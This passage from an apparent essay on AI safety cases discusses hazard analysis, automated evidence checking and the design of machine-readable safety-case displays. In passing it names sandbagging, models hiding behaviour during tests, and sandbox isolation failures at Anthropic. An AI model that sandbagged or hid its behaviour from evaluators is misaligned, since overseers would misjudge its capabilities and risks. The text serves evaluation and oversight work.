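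*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on where people use a model. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". In the paper, the argument about a general-purpose model supports a larger one about the system that contains it, which supports an ethical argument about who benefits and who bears the risks. The list of hazardous scenarios needs its own supporting argument about how people generated, reviewed and updated it.

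One of their examples shows what hazard analysis can achieve. Researchers trained a model to recommend drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in the dose of one of these drugs can cause dangerous changes in blood pressure. The model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The researchers added a penalty for sudden changes and retrained the model, which lowered the rate to 8%. A proof checker couldn't have shown the need for this penalty, which depends on the medical fact that sudden dose changes are dangerous.

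Unlike a chatbot, the sepsis model had one purpose and a known group of patients. Habli and colleagues accept that some abilities, such as hiding behavior during tests, are a concern in any context. But their focus on the whole system suits the isolation failures well, because when somebody left a connection open, the system around Anthropic's models became more dangerous even though the models were no more capable.

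The best argument for automation is the speed of change. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to Critical in 25 days and released Astra two days later. The change log of Astra's system card, its main safety document, shows that OpenAI (2026) updated some alignment evaluations on September 22 and, on September 29, added information about always-on agents powered by Astra. A full safety case would have needed attention at each of these five points, in under eight weeks.

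The amount of checking also grows quickly. A hypothetical case with ten risk models, two sets of tasks for each and three ways of running every set contains 60 results. If the developer updates the model every two weeks, somebody has to confirm 1,560 times a year that a result belongs to the current version. People are likely to make mistakes in such tedious work or stop doing it, but a program can do it in seconds. Habli and colleagues also want developers to update safety cases as systems change, so the two sides disagree less about automation than about what deserves the most attention.

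Nobody seems to have measured how often people miss outdated results in AI safety cases. The failures at OpenAI and Anthropic came from mistaken beliefs about what models would do and what they could reach, which is a reason for expert reviewers to spend their time on hazards and let software check version numbers. The software needs stored links and dates to do this, but not symbolic logic.

### What a machine-readable case should display

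Readers of a machine-readable safety case need to be able to tell which parts a program has checked and which depend on human judgment. The table shows one possible display for a hypothetical model.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Result of the proof | "The model can't cause serious cyber harm" follows from the four premises listed below. |
| Premises that no software has checked | Coverage, proxy and elicitation |
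| Reviewer of the elicitation premise | Name, employer and field; read the test plan and 40 of 600 transcripts |
| Evidence for the result premise | Tests on March 3, version 12 of the model, second edition of the tasks, safeguards off, 50 attempts per task |
| Open defeaters | A state might have better training data. Nobody has tested what the model does without a human user. |
| Risk owner | Name of the person who accepted the remaining risk, and the date |

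The list of unchecked premises should separate matters of definition from matters of fact. The 2024 template makes three assumptions without evidence. One is that conventional and novel attacks cover all attacks, which better definitions could make true. Another is that weak effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons a test might understate a model's ability. This is a matter of fact, so the list should show that it rests on somebody's judgment.

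A reviewer's name is useful only with a description of what the reviewer did. People who hadn't read the reports signed the Nimrod safety case. Recording that someone read 40 of 600 transcripts makes it harder to mistake a sample for a full review. If the record also includes the reviewer's specialty, a reader can ask whether a network security specialist was the right person to judge sandbagging.

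Evidence needs a date, a model version and the test settings. OpenAI's September update shows that it also needs the test's version number, because a model's scores on old and new versions of a test may not be comparable.

Open defeaters should appear next to the claims they could undermine, where an executive will see them. Goemans and colleagues include several defeaters in their template and offer no remedy for some, such as the possibility that a novel attack causes harm before the developer can respond. Publishing every defeater in a cyber safety case could help attackers, so a public version might give only the number of open defeaters and the names of the outside bodies that have seen them.

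The display also has to make clear what the top claim means. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a trial safety case for a coding agent, with defeaters and evidence recorded for its claims. The case's top claim is that the agent could be shown to be safe to deploy once certain controls and evidence are in place, not that it is safe to deploy now. The case is meant to help a manager decide whether to fund more work. A green light next to the word "safe" would wrongly suggest to the manager that the agent is ready to deploy.

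"Verified" causes the same problem, because people could use it for any of these:

- the record is in the correct format;
- the test result belongs to this version of the model;
- the conclusion follows from the listed premises;
- a measured score is above or below a threshold;
- a named person judged the evidence to be good enough.

A display should use a different word for each kind of check, such as "formatted", "matched", "derived", "measured" and "reviewed". For the premise that a test environment has no internet connection, "reviewed" might mean that a partner company confirmed it by email, while "measured" would mean that a program tried to connect that morning and failed. In the environment that Anthropic's models were using, the program would probably have connected.
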